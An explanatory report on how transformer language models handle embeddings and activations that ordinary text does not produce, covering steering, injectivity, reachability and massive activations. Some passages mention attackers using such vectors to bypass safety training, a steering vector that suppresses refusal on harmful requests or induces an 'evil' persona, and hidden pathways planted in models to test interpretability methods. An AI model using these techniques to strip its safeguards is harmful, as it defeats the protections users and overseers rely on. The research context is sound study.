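# How language models behave on embeddings and activations that ordinary text does not produce

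## How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any text, how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. A chatbot draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Text is a string of discrete symbols, but the network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of real numbers, and during training it receives only vectors produced by real text. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can put in other vectors, such as the midpoint between two words, the result of a numerical search, or an internal state shifted a long way in some direction. Researchers call such vectors "off-manifold", a term that comes from picturing data geometrically. Engineers use them to change a model's tone or to adapt it to a task without changing its weights, and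 attackers use them to bypass its safety training. A common claim is that they make a model's output erratic or unsafe.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because its weights and code are public.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word pieces and symbols. It then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation, "Hello this is a test" becomes 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263 and 1243. The 1 marks the start of the sequence, and the other five stand for the five words. Llama 2's default vocabulary has 32,000 entries.

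The network uses each token's number only as a label to pick a row from the embedding matrix, a table with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. That row is the token embedding, the learned vector that represents one vocabulary item at the model's input. After the lookup, the sentence is a 6 by 4,096 grid of real numbers, and the network uses no discrete symbols until it produces a new token.

Each of the six positions now has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and 32 layers add to it in turn. A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, which in simplified notation is:

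hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Here hₗ is the activation at one position after layer l, and h₀ is the token embedding. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector at "test" is the token embedding of "test" plus 64 added vectors, two from each layer.

Attention moves information between positions. For the vector at "test", an attention head computes a score against the vector at every position up to and including its own, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up transformed copies of those vectors, weighted by these numbers. Information therefore moves from "Hello" to "test" but not back. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list (11,008 numbers by default), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result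 by a second matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers.

A normalisation layer comes before each block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that Llama 2 uses a variant that divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. After the division every vector has length √4096 = 64, so the block receives the direction of the residual stream but not its size. If an experimenter doubles an activation, the next block's output is unchanged. But that output is then added to a stream twice as long, so it changes the stream's direction less. Not every model uses this layout. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) covers some that normalise after the blocks, and one, ModernBERT-base, that also normalises the embedding.

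After the last layer, the network normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, the next-token probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights, including the embedding matrix, so that these probabilities are high for the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. The network produces a complete set of probabilities for any finite input vectors, and softmax has no separate output to indicate that an input makes no sense.

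### Where other vectors can enter

White-box access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations, rather than only send it text. It lets an experimenter intervene in two places.

Some software lets users give a model vectors directly as input. Hugging Face's code for Llama 2 has an optional argument, `inputs_embeds`, that replaces the embedding lookup with vectors the user supplies. The array must have the right shape, which for the 7B model is a row of 4,096 numbers for each position, but the numbers can be anything. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has a similar option. Its *Prompt Embedding Inputs* page says that a model "is not limited to processing only the embeddings corresponding to its token vocabulary". Users can also place such vectors between pieces of ordinary text in a chat message. The page warns that an array of the wrong shape may crash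 the engine and that operators should enable the option only for trusted users. Enabling it gives people who connect over a network part of white-box access to the model.

The other place to change a vector is the residual stream. In PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to run these models, a programmer can attach a "hook" to any layer. A hook is a function that runs after the layer has computed its output and can replace that output. A hook on layer 15 might add a fixed vector to the activation, swap in the activation from another text, or fill the position with random numbers. The later layers then run on whatever the hook returned.

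The model's arithmetic works on any vector of 4,096 numbers, whether or not a text could have produced it. There are far more possible vectors than tokens in the vocabulary. Fifteen coordinates with only two possible values each would be enough to give every token its own vector, and the model has 4,096 coordinates, each with a continuous range of values.

### The manifold picture

The usual way to think about unfamiliar vectors comes from images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and almost every such list looks like television static. Recognisable pictures occupy a small part of the space of all such lists. According to the manifold hypothesis, that part is a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) uses faces as the example. A small step along the surface changes the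 expression or the pose, and a step off it gives noise. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) explains that the surface is not flat, since the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of the surface that images lie on from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a sheet, so the growth rate gives the dimension. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they got between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted. They checked the method on artificial images whose dimension they had capped, but the estimates are probably still too low. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio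 Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), later work showed that estimates of this type fall far short. A newer method gives 66 dimensions for handwritten images of the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while Pope and colleagues got 7 to 13 for the whole set of digits. The newer estimates are still far below the 784 pixels in each image, but the exact figures are not reliable.

Training covers only this thin part of the space, but the network also produces outputs everywhere else. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies those outputs in a case simple enough for proofs. A two-layer network learns to sort inputs into two classes, and its training inputs all lie in a linear subspace, so they have no component in some directions. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a first-layer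 neuron's weights by adding multiples of training inputs, so it never changes the weights in those directions. Those weights keep their random initial values, which still affect the output for inputs outside the subspace.

Suppose ℓ of the d input directions are unused, and k of the m neurons are active on a given input. Melamed and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the slope of the output in the unused directions is at least √(kℓ / 2md). With half the directions unused and half the neurons active, this bound is about 0.35 regardless of d. The inputs have length around √d, and the output grows far more slowly than that, so a change that is tiny relative to the input may be enough to flip the answer. The paper also proves that such a change exists if the unused directions greatly outnumber the neurons. Smaller initial random weights and a penalty on large weights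 during training both make the network more resistant to such changes.

A transformer differs from this toy in nearly every respect. Its embedding matrix has many more rows than columns, so the token embeddings can span all 4,096 dimensions, leaving no direction completely unused. The weaker idea that still applies is that training shapes the function at the points it visits, and the function's values far from those points are by-products.

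An image classifier's high confidence does not show that an input resembles its training data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until a classifier gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. Some of the resulting images still look like noise to a person. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the images that pass the threshold spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while natural images of one class spread over roughly 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, gave a similar result even for a caption of random letters. The 130,000 figure shows that such images lie all over the space, but it does not measure how often a random image would get a confident label, because the search starts from noise, which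 itself varies in every direction.

Applying this picture to language takes some care, because text consists of separate tokens rather than a smooth surface, and authors disagree about where "off the manifold" begins for a language model. Only experiments on language models can show whether they behave like the classifier that labels noise as cats when their inputs are far from their training data.

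### Directions, added vectors and fluency

Much of the research on activations relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits this formulation to Elhage and colleagues (2022). In a classic example from older word vectors, the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands close to "Paris". Probes and steering experiments support the hypothesis for many concepts, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with substantial evidence of exceptions.

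A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while using few directions at once, in the hope that each direction will match something a person can name. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B that has 65,536 directions for activations of 4,096 numbers. Its sum never exactly matches the original activation.

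If a concept is a direction, adding that direction to the activations should make the concept appear in the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe an example in which subtracting a multiple α of the sentiment direction u from the residual stream, x ← x − αu, makes the model write text of the opposite sentiment. A larger α moves the result further from the activation that the text produced, and strong steering tends to make the writing worse.

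Perplexity is the usual measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The model assigns a text of n tokens a probability, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Perplexity is this probability raised to the power −1/n. For example, if every token has a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Fluent prose has a lower perplexity than incoherent strings of words, but a text that repeats one phrase many times can also score low.

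Researchers can add a direction to a model's activations, replace the activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) inexact reconstruction of them, or feed in a hand-made input embedding. Each of these can give the remaining layers vectors that no training text produced, and the layers still compute on them. This report describes what models do with such vectors.

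## What counts as off-manifold when inputs are discrete tokens

Researchers use "off-manifold" in at least four senses, and a vector can be off-manifold in one sense and ordinary in another. An author who calls a vector off-manifold may mean that:

- it is not a token embedding;
- it lies outside the reachable set, which contains the activations that some sequence of real tokens produces in the unmodified model;
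- it lies outside the typical region, the part of activation space where activations from ordinary text concentrate;
- it lies outside the working range, so that the later layers no longer compute with it properly.

Anyone with the weights can easily check whether a vector is a token embedding by comparing it with every row of the embedding matrix. This check makes sense only at the input, because every later activation also contains what the layers have added.

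The reachable set also has an exact definition, but it is too large to list. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. The sequences don't have to make sense, so the set includes the activations produced by randomly chosen tokens.

The typical region excludes most random strings. Unlike the reachable set, it has volume, so a natural activation shifted very slightly is still typical even though no prompt produces it. The region has no sharp edge, so a researcher has to define it by choosing a sample of text, a measure of distance and a cut-off.

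Whether a vector is in the working range depends on how the rest of the network processes it. A loose definition requires only fluent output, while a stricter one requires the later layers to reach their answer by the same mechanism they use on natural activations.

### Distance from ordinary activations and correct computation

Much of the evidence on how language models work comes from causal interventions, in which a researcher replaces part of an activation, often with the corresponding part from another text, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that the altered activations often leave the region typical of natural activations, even when every part comes from a natural activation. Their simplest case is a disc of radius r. Combining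 the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They found the same effect in language models with three common methods, one of which was replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions.

Moving an activation outside the typical region can have no effect on later computation. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, however long v is. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the whole computation after a given layer, ψ. They define the behavioural null-space as the set of vectors v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) at every activation x under study. In a real transformer, few long shifts meet this condition exactly, because normalisation fixes the length of what the next block receives. A long addition therefore shrinks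 everything else in that input, even if the block's weights map the added direction to zero.

Grant and colleagues call a shift "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. The model may then produce the output the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism that plays no part in its normal behaviour. They stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming. A shift that doesn't change the final output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

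If such cases always lay far from natural activations, a distance measure would catch them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway switches on only when a signal inside the model exceeds the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so the models answer those prompts as before. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions meant to flip an answer, for example from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

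Each distance measure's score is the probability that a success through a planted pathway lies further from natural activations than a genuine success does, so 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from a flat surface fitted to the nearest ones scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, where successes through the planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task.

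A test of the later layers did better. Liu and Chen forced every later neuron back into the range it takes in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left their natural range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

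The planted pathways show that an activation can look typical and still lead to the wrong computation, but it is unclear how often real models contain similar pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% in one setting, where Liu and Chen barred their search method from using the directions that normally carry the answer. These figures are probably too low because their detector would miss unusual combinations.

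### Why almost no steered activation matches a prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could put a model into the same internal state as activation steering. They argue that the function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in activation space, and that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. They use "off the manifold" to mean outside the set of activations that prompts can produce.

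The vocabulary and the context window (the longest input a model accepts) are both finite, so there are finitely many prompts. Mishra and colleagues argue that the activations of all these prompts are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and they call everything between these points "holes".

Suppose we add a vector v to a natural activation r. The result is another natural activation r′ only if v = r′ − r, and there are finitely many such vectors. If an experimenter draws v from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, the probability that r + v is a natural activation is zero.

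Real steering vectors are not random, however. They are usually a difference of means, the average activation of prompts that show some trait minus the average for prompts that lack it. Because the vector comes from the model's own activations, it could in principle be on the list. With a single prompt on each side it certainly is, because the vector is then r(x) − r(y), and adding it to the last activation of prompt y gives exactly that of prompt x.

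To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues borrow a method from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who proved a result about ordinary prompts. A function is injective if no two inputs share an output. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Their proof treats the weights as the variable. Fix two prompts s and s′, and for each setting θ of the weights define

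h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the last-token activation. The prompts collide exactly where h(θ) = 0.

The proof works because h is real-analytic, which means that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function cannot be flat in one place and vary in another, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the points where sin x crosses the axis or the circle where x² + y² − 1 is zero. The ReLU function, max(0, x), is not analytic, and it is zero on half the line. A transformer is real-analytic in its weights if each of its parts is, and the nonlinear functions in most current models, such as GELU and SiLU, qualify.

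It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two prompts produce different activations. If the prompts differ in the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers, so that the activation is just the token embedding plus a position vector, and choose different embeddings for the two tokens. If the prompts differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first mismatch to the last position. The proof only requires that such settings exist, even though a language model with those weights would be useless.

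"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random draw of the initial weights. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the weights still avoid collisions with probability one after any finite number of gradient descent steps, even though training does not change them randomly. They treat each step as a map from weights to weights. Outside a set of zero volume, this map only stretches and bends the space locally, so it cannot squash a region that has volume onto the collision set, which has none. Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

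Mishra and colleagues replace r(s; θ) in this argument with the steered activation and get three theorems:

- If both the weights and the steering vector are random, a steered activation almost surely differs from every natural activation of every prompt.
- The same holds for a difference-of-means vector, provided each side has at least two prompts and the prompts vary in length and wording.
- If someone picks a vector that forces a match at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next position.

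The third theorem concerns a fixed vector added at every position. An experimenter who can add a different vector at each position can copy another prompt's activations position by position, which puts the model in a state that text can produce. Copying the activation at only one position gives a vector that is reachable on its own, but the activations at neighbouring positions come from a different text.

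### Conditions on the proof

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, sharpened the injectivity result. For each layer there are two possibilities. Either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or no pair collides for nearly all settings of the weights. He places ReLU models slightly outside the formal scope, although he expects the same picture to hold for them.

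Some pairs of prompts do produce the same activation whatever the weights are. The proofs assume that the model adds a position vector to each token embedding, as GPT-2 does, but Llama models encode position by rotating the vectors used to compute attention scores. With this method, if a prompt is one token repeated, attention averages identical vectors and returns that same vector whatever the scores are, so "a" and "a a" end in the same activation. Llama 2's tokenizer avoids this case by putting a start marker in front of every text.

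The theorems also assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations, which can make many nearby vectors identical. He found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

The evidence for injectivity is strong at ordinary precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models, counting a pair as a collision if its distance was below 10⁻⁶. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In two models, they also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten closest prompts, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collision.

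### Inverting natural and steered activations

Injectivity means that an activation determines its prompt in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the text from the activations at every position of one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt computes the activation for each of a, b and c and keeps the token that matches. It then compares "a a", "a b" and "a c" against the second activation, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size, and using gradients to guess which tokens to try first greatly reduces it. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens, ten of them random token strings, without an error and in 28 seconds each on average.

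SipIt also tolerates noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens after the same prefix. If each activation is off by less than Δ/2, the true token is still the nearest, and SipIt returns the original prompt.

Mishra and colleagues applied SipIt to three small chat models, one each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with about half a billion to one billion weights. They steered the models with a vector that suppresses refusal on ten harmful requests, and with a vector that induces an "evil" persona on ten other questions. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models. On steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the steered one.

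This failure means that, up to numerical precision, no prompt of any length matches the steered activations position by position from the start. The first activation depends only on the first token, so trying the whole vocabulary there is a complete search. A longer prompt might still match the steered activations at its later positions. Mishra and colleagues looked for one by putting up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the query. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. In the other models, the distance stayed flat or rose slightly.

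They also forced a match by taking the nearest token at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered the recovered prompt normally, without the steered behavior. The recovery has a simple explanation if the vector is added only at the layer SipIt reads. Each steered activation is then its natural counterpart plus the same vector, so the original token stays nearest unless another token's activation lies far enough in the direction of that vector. There is little reason to expect a direction for refusal or an evil persona to point from one token's activation to another's.

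### What the theorems leave open

The three theorems hold for steering vectors of any length, so adding one of length one billionth moves an activation out of the reachable set as surely as adding one of length one thousand. But a transformer is a continuous function, so the tiny vector has a negligible effect on the next-token probabilities, and on real hardware most of it would disappear in rounding. If the shift is shorter than Δ/2, SipIt assigns the result to the original prompt. An unreachable activation is therefore not a sign that the model's output will get worse.

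Mishra and colleagues, for example, used a persona vector at strength 1, where the text was coherent, because the Llama and Gemma models wrote garbage at strength 2. Steering at either strength moves activations out of the reachable set, so something else must cause the garbage. This also limits what the theorems show about safety, because a prompt could produce the same behaviour by bringing the model close to a steered state without matching it exactly.

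Mishra and colleagues leave two questions for later work: how close steered activations come to those of some real prompt, and when rounding produces exact matches. Some changes to activations are reachable by construction, because they result from changing the prompt. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the effect of adding an instruction to a prompt can be written as a change to the activations of the response. That change depends on the instruction, the original prompt and the response so far, while ordinary steering adds one fixed vector. The paper looks for simpler functions that imitate such changes. An imitation would almost surely produce activations outside the reachable set, but a good one might come very close to it.

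What is reachable also depends on which inputs count. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, showed that a transformer that normalises before each block can produce any output vectors at all if the user may supply any input vectors. Take one block, which turns x into x + f(N(x)), where N is the normalisation and f the attention or feed-forward part. To reach a target y, one needs an x with

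x = y − f(N(x))

Normalisation keeps N(x) within a fixed distance of zero, so the length of f(N(x)) is at most some number M. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the required x. Repeating this argument block by block leads back to the input.

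Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2 with input vectors that made the final layer output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 news article, written years after GPT-2 was trained. They point out that the result does not apply to prompts made of tokens. It also does not imply that suitable vectors are easy to find or resemble text. Still, if a user can supply raw vectors, as `inputs_embeds` allows, there may be an input that exactly produces an activation no text can produce.

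### Five hard cases

Whether an input that people actually use counts as off-manifold depends on which of the four senses is meant. Most entries in the last two columns are judgements based on how the models work, and only measurement can confirm or refute them.

| Input | Token embedding? | Reachable by text? | In the typical region? | Do later layers compute properly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token string | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear, though the activations still identify every token |
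| Rarely trained token | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful, since training barely shaped its vector |
| Midpoint of two token embeddings | No | No, barring coincidence | Depends on the two tokens | Needs an experiment |
| Image embedding in a multimodal model | No | No, barring coincidence | Yes, if ordinary input includes images | Yes, for images like those in training |
| Soft prompt | No | No, barring coincidence | Nothing in its training ensures it | On the task it was trained for, to the extent that training succeeded |

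A rarely trained token is the clearest example of an input that any user can type but that may still fall outside the model's working range. Its embedding is a row of the embedding matrix, but the layers rarely processed it during training.

Geometry alone can give a mixed answer about whether the midpoint of two token embeddings is off-manifold. If the embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, their midpoint is only 71% as long as either. The residual stream then starts out shorter, so the first block's output changes its direction more than usual. For two near-synonyms, the midpoint may be close to both embeddings, and the change in length is small.

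A multimodal model uses a separate network to convert images into vectors, which it places among the token embeddings. No text produces such vectors, but the model has trained on many of them, so its later layers have learned to process them. They count as typical only if the sample that defines "ordinary" contains images. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the injectivity of multimodal models as an open problem.

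A soft prompt consists of input vectors that gradient descent has adjusted until the model performs some task. Mishra and colleagues state that their result does not extend to soft prompts, but they tried and failed to imitate steering with 1 to 15 soft tokens. This suggests that a short soft prompt is far more limited than the unrestricted inputs in Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem.

### Whether "manifold" is the right word

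A manifold is a space that looks flat and has the same number of dimensions around every point, like the surface of a ball. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings are manifolds in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They estimated the dimension from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, as Pope and colleagues did for images. On a d-dimensional manifold, a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance is a straight line with slope d. A sudden change of slope is evidence of a kink, a pinch or a place where surfaces of different dimension meet.

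Robinson and colleagues found statistically significant changes at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma, 40 in Mistral and 54 in Pythia. These are around 0.1% of each vocabulary, but a non-significant result at a token does not show that the region around it is smooth. The estimated dimension also varies widely within one model, whereas a single manifold would have one dimension throughout. At small distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have an estimate of 20 or less and a quarter have 531 or more.

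Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their test is valid only for distances below the manifold's "reach", which is small where the surface bends sharply. They estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, some of the rejections may come from a strongly curved manifold. A smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points if it bends enough, so the result is best read as evidence against a gently curved surface of constant dimension. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will give less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

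The objection matters for methods that assume local flatness, such as projecting a steered activation onto a flat patch fitted to its neighbours. It matters less for the claim that an activation is far from anything ordinary text produces, which requires only a distribution and a distance measure. Robinson and colleagues also tested only token embeddings, and the set of activations inside a model may have a different shape. It is therefore safest to use "off-manifold" loosely to mean "outside the typical region", without implying a smooth surface. "Unreachable" is the better word for a vector that no prompt can produce.

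## What typical activations look like

Ordinary activations vary with the model, the layer and the position in the text, so a researcher has to know what is ordinary in each case before calling an activation atypical. Activations at the first position differ so much from the rest that they can distort almost any average that includes them.

### Growth across layers

The norm, or length, of an activation is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of short texts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and recorded the norm at every layer and position. At positions after the first, the norm grew about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, almost a fivefold increase overall. Most of the other models they tried showed long stretches of similar growth, but in some, including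 members of the GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the norm fell in the later layers.

Heimersheim and Turner favour an explanation based on normalisation. To erase a vector that an earlier layer wrote, a later layer would have to write its exact negative, but it receives only a normalised copy of the residual stream, which lacks the length it has to match. Writing new vectors slightly larger than the old ones is easier, and the old content then shrinks as a share of the total. They did not prove this, but they tested whether the growth is built into the weights. When they fed random vectors of a fixed size into the feed-forward blocks, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 still grew by about 4.5% per layer, so at least part of the growth comes from larger weights in later layers.

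Activation norms also differ between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports norms at five layers of three models. Across those layers, the average norm grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J, 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in a Llama model. At each layer, the average norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in the Llama model. The length of a steering vector therefore means little unless it is divided by the average norm at the same layer of the same model.

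### The thin shell

Within a single layer, the norms are much more alike. Some of this is a general property of vectors with many coordinates. If d coordinates are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the squared length averages dσ² and has a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). The length itself is then close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2, so its relative spread is

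1 / √(2d)

For d = 4,096 this is 1.1%. Such vectors lie in a thin shell around the centre, and practically none lie near the centre itself.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, looked for this shell in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The standard deviation of the norm was 2.3% to 3.6% of its mean, which is 2.3 to 3.2 times what the formula predicts. For the 8B Llama chat model it was 3.2%, which the formula would predict for about 490 independent coordinates rather than the model's 4,096. The spread shrank with model width at roughly the predicted rate. One model, Llama 70B, exceeded Guda's limit of three times the prediction, which he attributes to storing its weights at 4-bit precision.

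Guda's figures probably understate the thickness of the shell, because they come from the last token of 40 prompts that ask for a one-word answer, and the examples he prints all end with "Final answer:". *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) used the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread ranged from 7.2% to 13.4% in the first three layers and from 1.7% to 8.0% in later layers. Across eight models, the highest spread after the first three layers was 14.6%. Varied text gives a thicker shell, but most activations at one layer still have similar lengths.

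Activations can lie in a thin shell, meaning their lengths are almost equal, even if their coordinates don't behave like independent noise. This would happen, for example, if every activation were the sum of the same large vector and a small varying one.

### Anisotropy

Ordinary activations do share such a component. Activations from unrelated texts tend to point in similar directions, a property known as anisotropy. The usual reference for it, which Guda also cites, is Ethayarajh's 2019 comparison of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. To see how a shared component produces the effect, write each activation as h = μ + e, where μ is the average activation at the layer and e is the deviation from it, with typical length s. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the deviations of two unrelated texts are often close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between the two activations is then about

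‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²)

A cosine of 1 means two activations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the average activation is as long as a typical deviation from it, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.5. In that case, a cosine of 0.5 between two raw activations is no evidence that the texts have anything in common, so researchers often subtract the average before comparing activations.

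Even after that subtraction, activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Papers also call this "anisotropy", and it matters more than the other kind for deciding which shifts are unusual.

### Massive activations

A few coordinates are large enough to dominate the length of any vector that contains them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, use "activation" for a single coordinate rather than the whole vector. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer. Later work, including *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), restates this criterion. When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at one middle layer are massive. The largest has a magnitude of around 2,600, and the median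 is 0.2. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest is 7,100 and the median is 0.3.

Massive values always appear in the same coordinates, which in Llama 2 7B are numbers 1415 and 2533. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, found that the matrix that computes attention queries has unusually large entries for coordinate 2533 in all 32 of the model's layers. Massive values also appear at predictable tokens. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, while in Llama 2 13B they appear only at the first token. Mixtral also has them at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". In Llama 2 7B, they arise entirely within the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

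The text has little influence on these values. Across 100 long sequences, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs them by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear:

| Change to Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set the massive values to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
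| Set each to its average over many texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. The model needs the few very large values, but they carry almost no information about the text. Replacing four values out of 40,000 can therefore push the model outside the range where it works normally, while adding a vector of the same size elsewhere might have no effect.

Other coordinates have large but less extreme values. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these "outlier features" in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, using an older definition that requires magnitudes above 6 at many tokens and layers. None of these coordinates had massive values.

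### Why the first position differs

Attention carries no information from later tokens to earlier ones, so the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. If a tokenizer puts the same start token in front of every text, as Llama's does, then at any given layer the first position has the same activation for every text.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the large values to one layer, whose feed-forward block amplifies the first token's vector to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, also found that the values first arise in a feed-forward block. The residual stream then carries them forward, and near the end the model cancels them by writing the opposite values. In Llama 3.1 8B, an early layer writes about −300.5 into coordinate 788 at the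 first position, and the last layer writes +299.75 into the same coordinate at that position. Heimersheim and Turner argue that erasing is difficult in general but easy here, because the vector to cancel is always the same.

Normalisation then leaves little of the first token's vector except its two massive coordinates. These are 2,557 and −1,507, which give the vector a length of about 2,970. Llama 2 7B divides the vector by 46 to bring its length to 64, so the massive coordinates become 55 and −32, and a median coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Before its learned rescaling, the next block receives almost the same two numbers from this position in any text.

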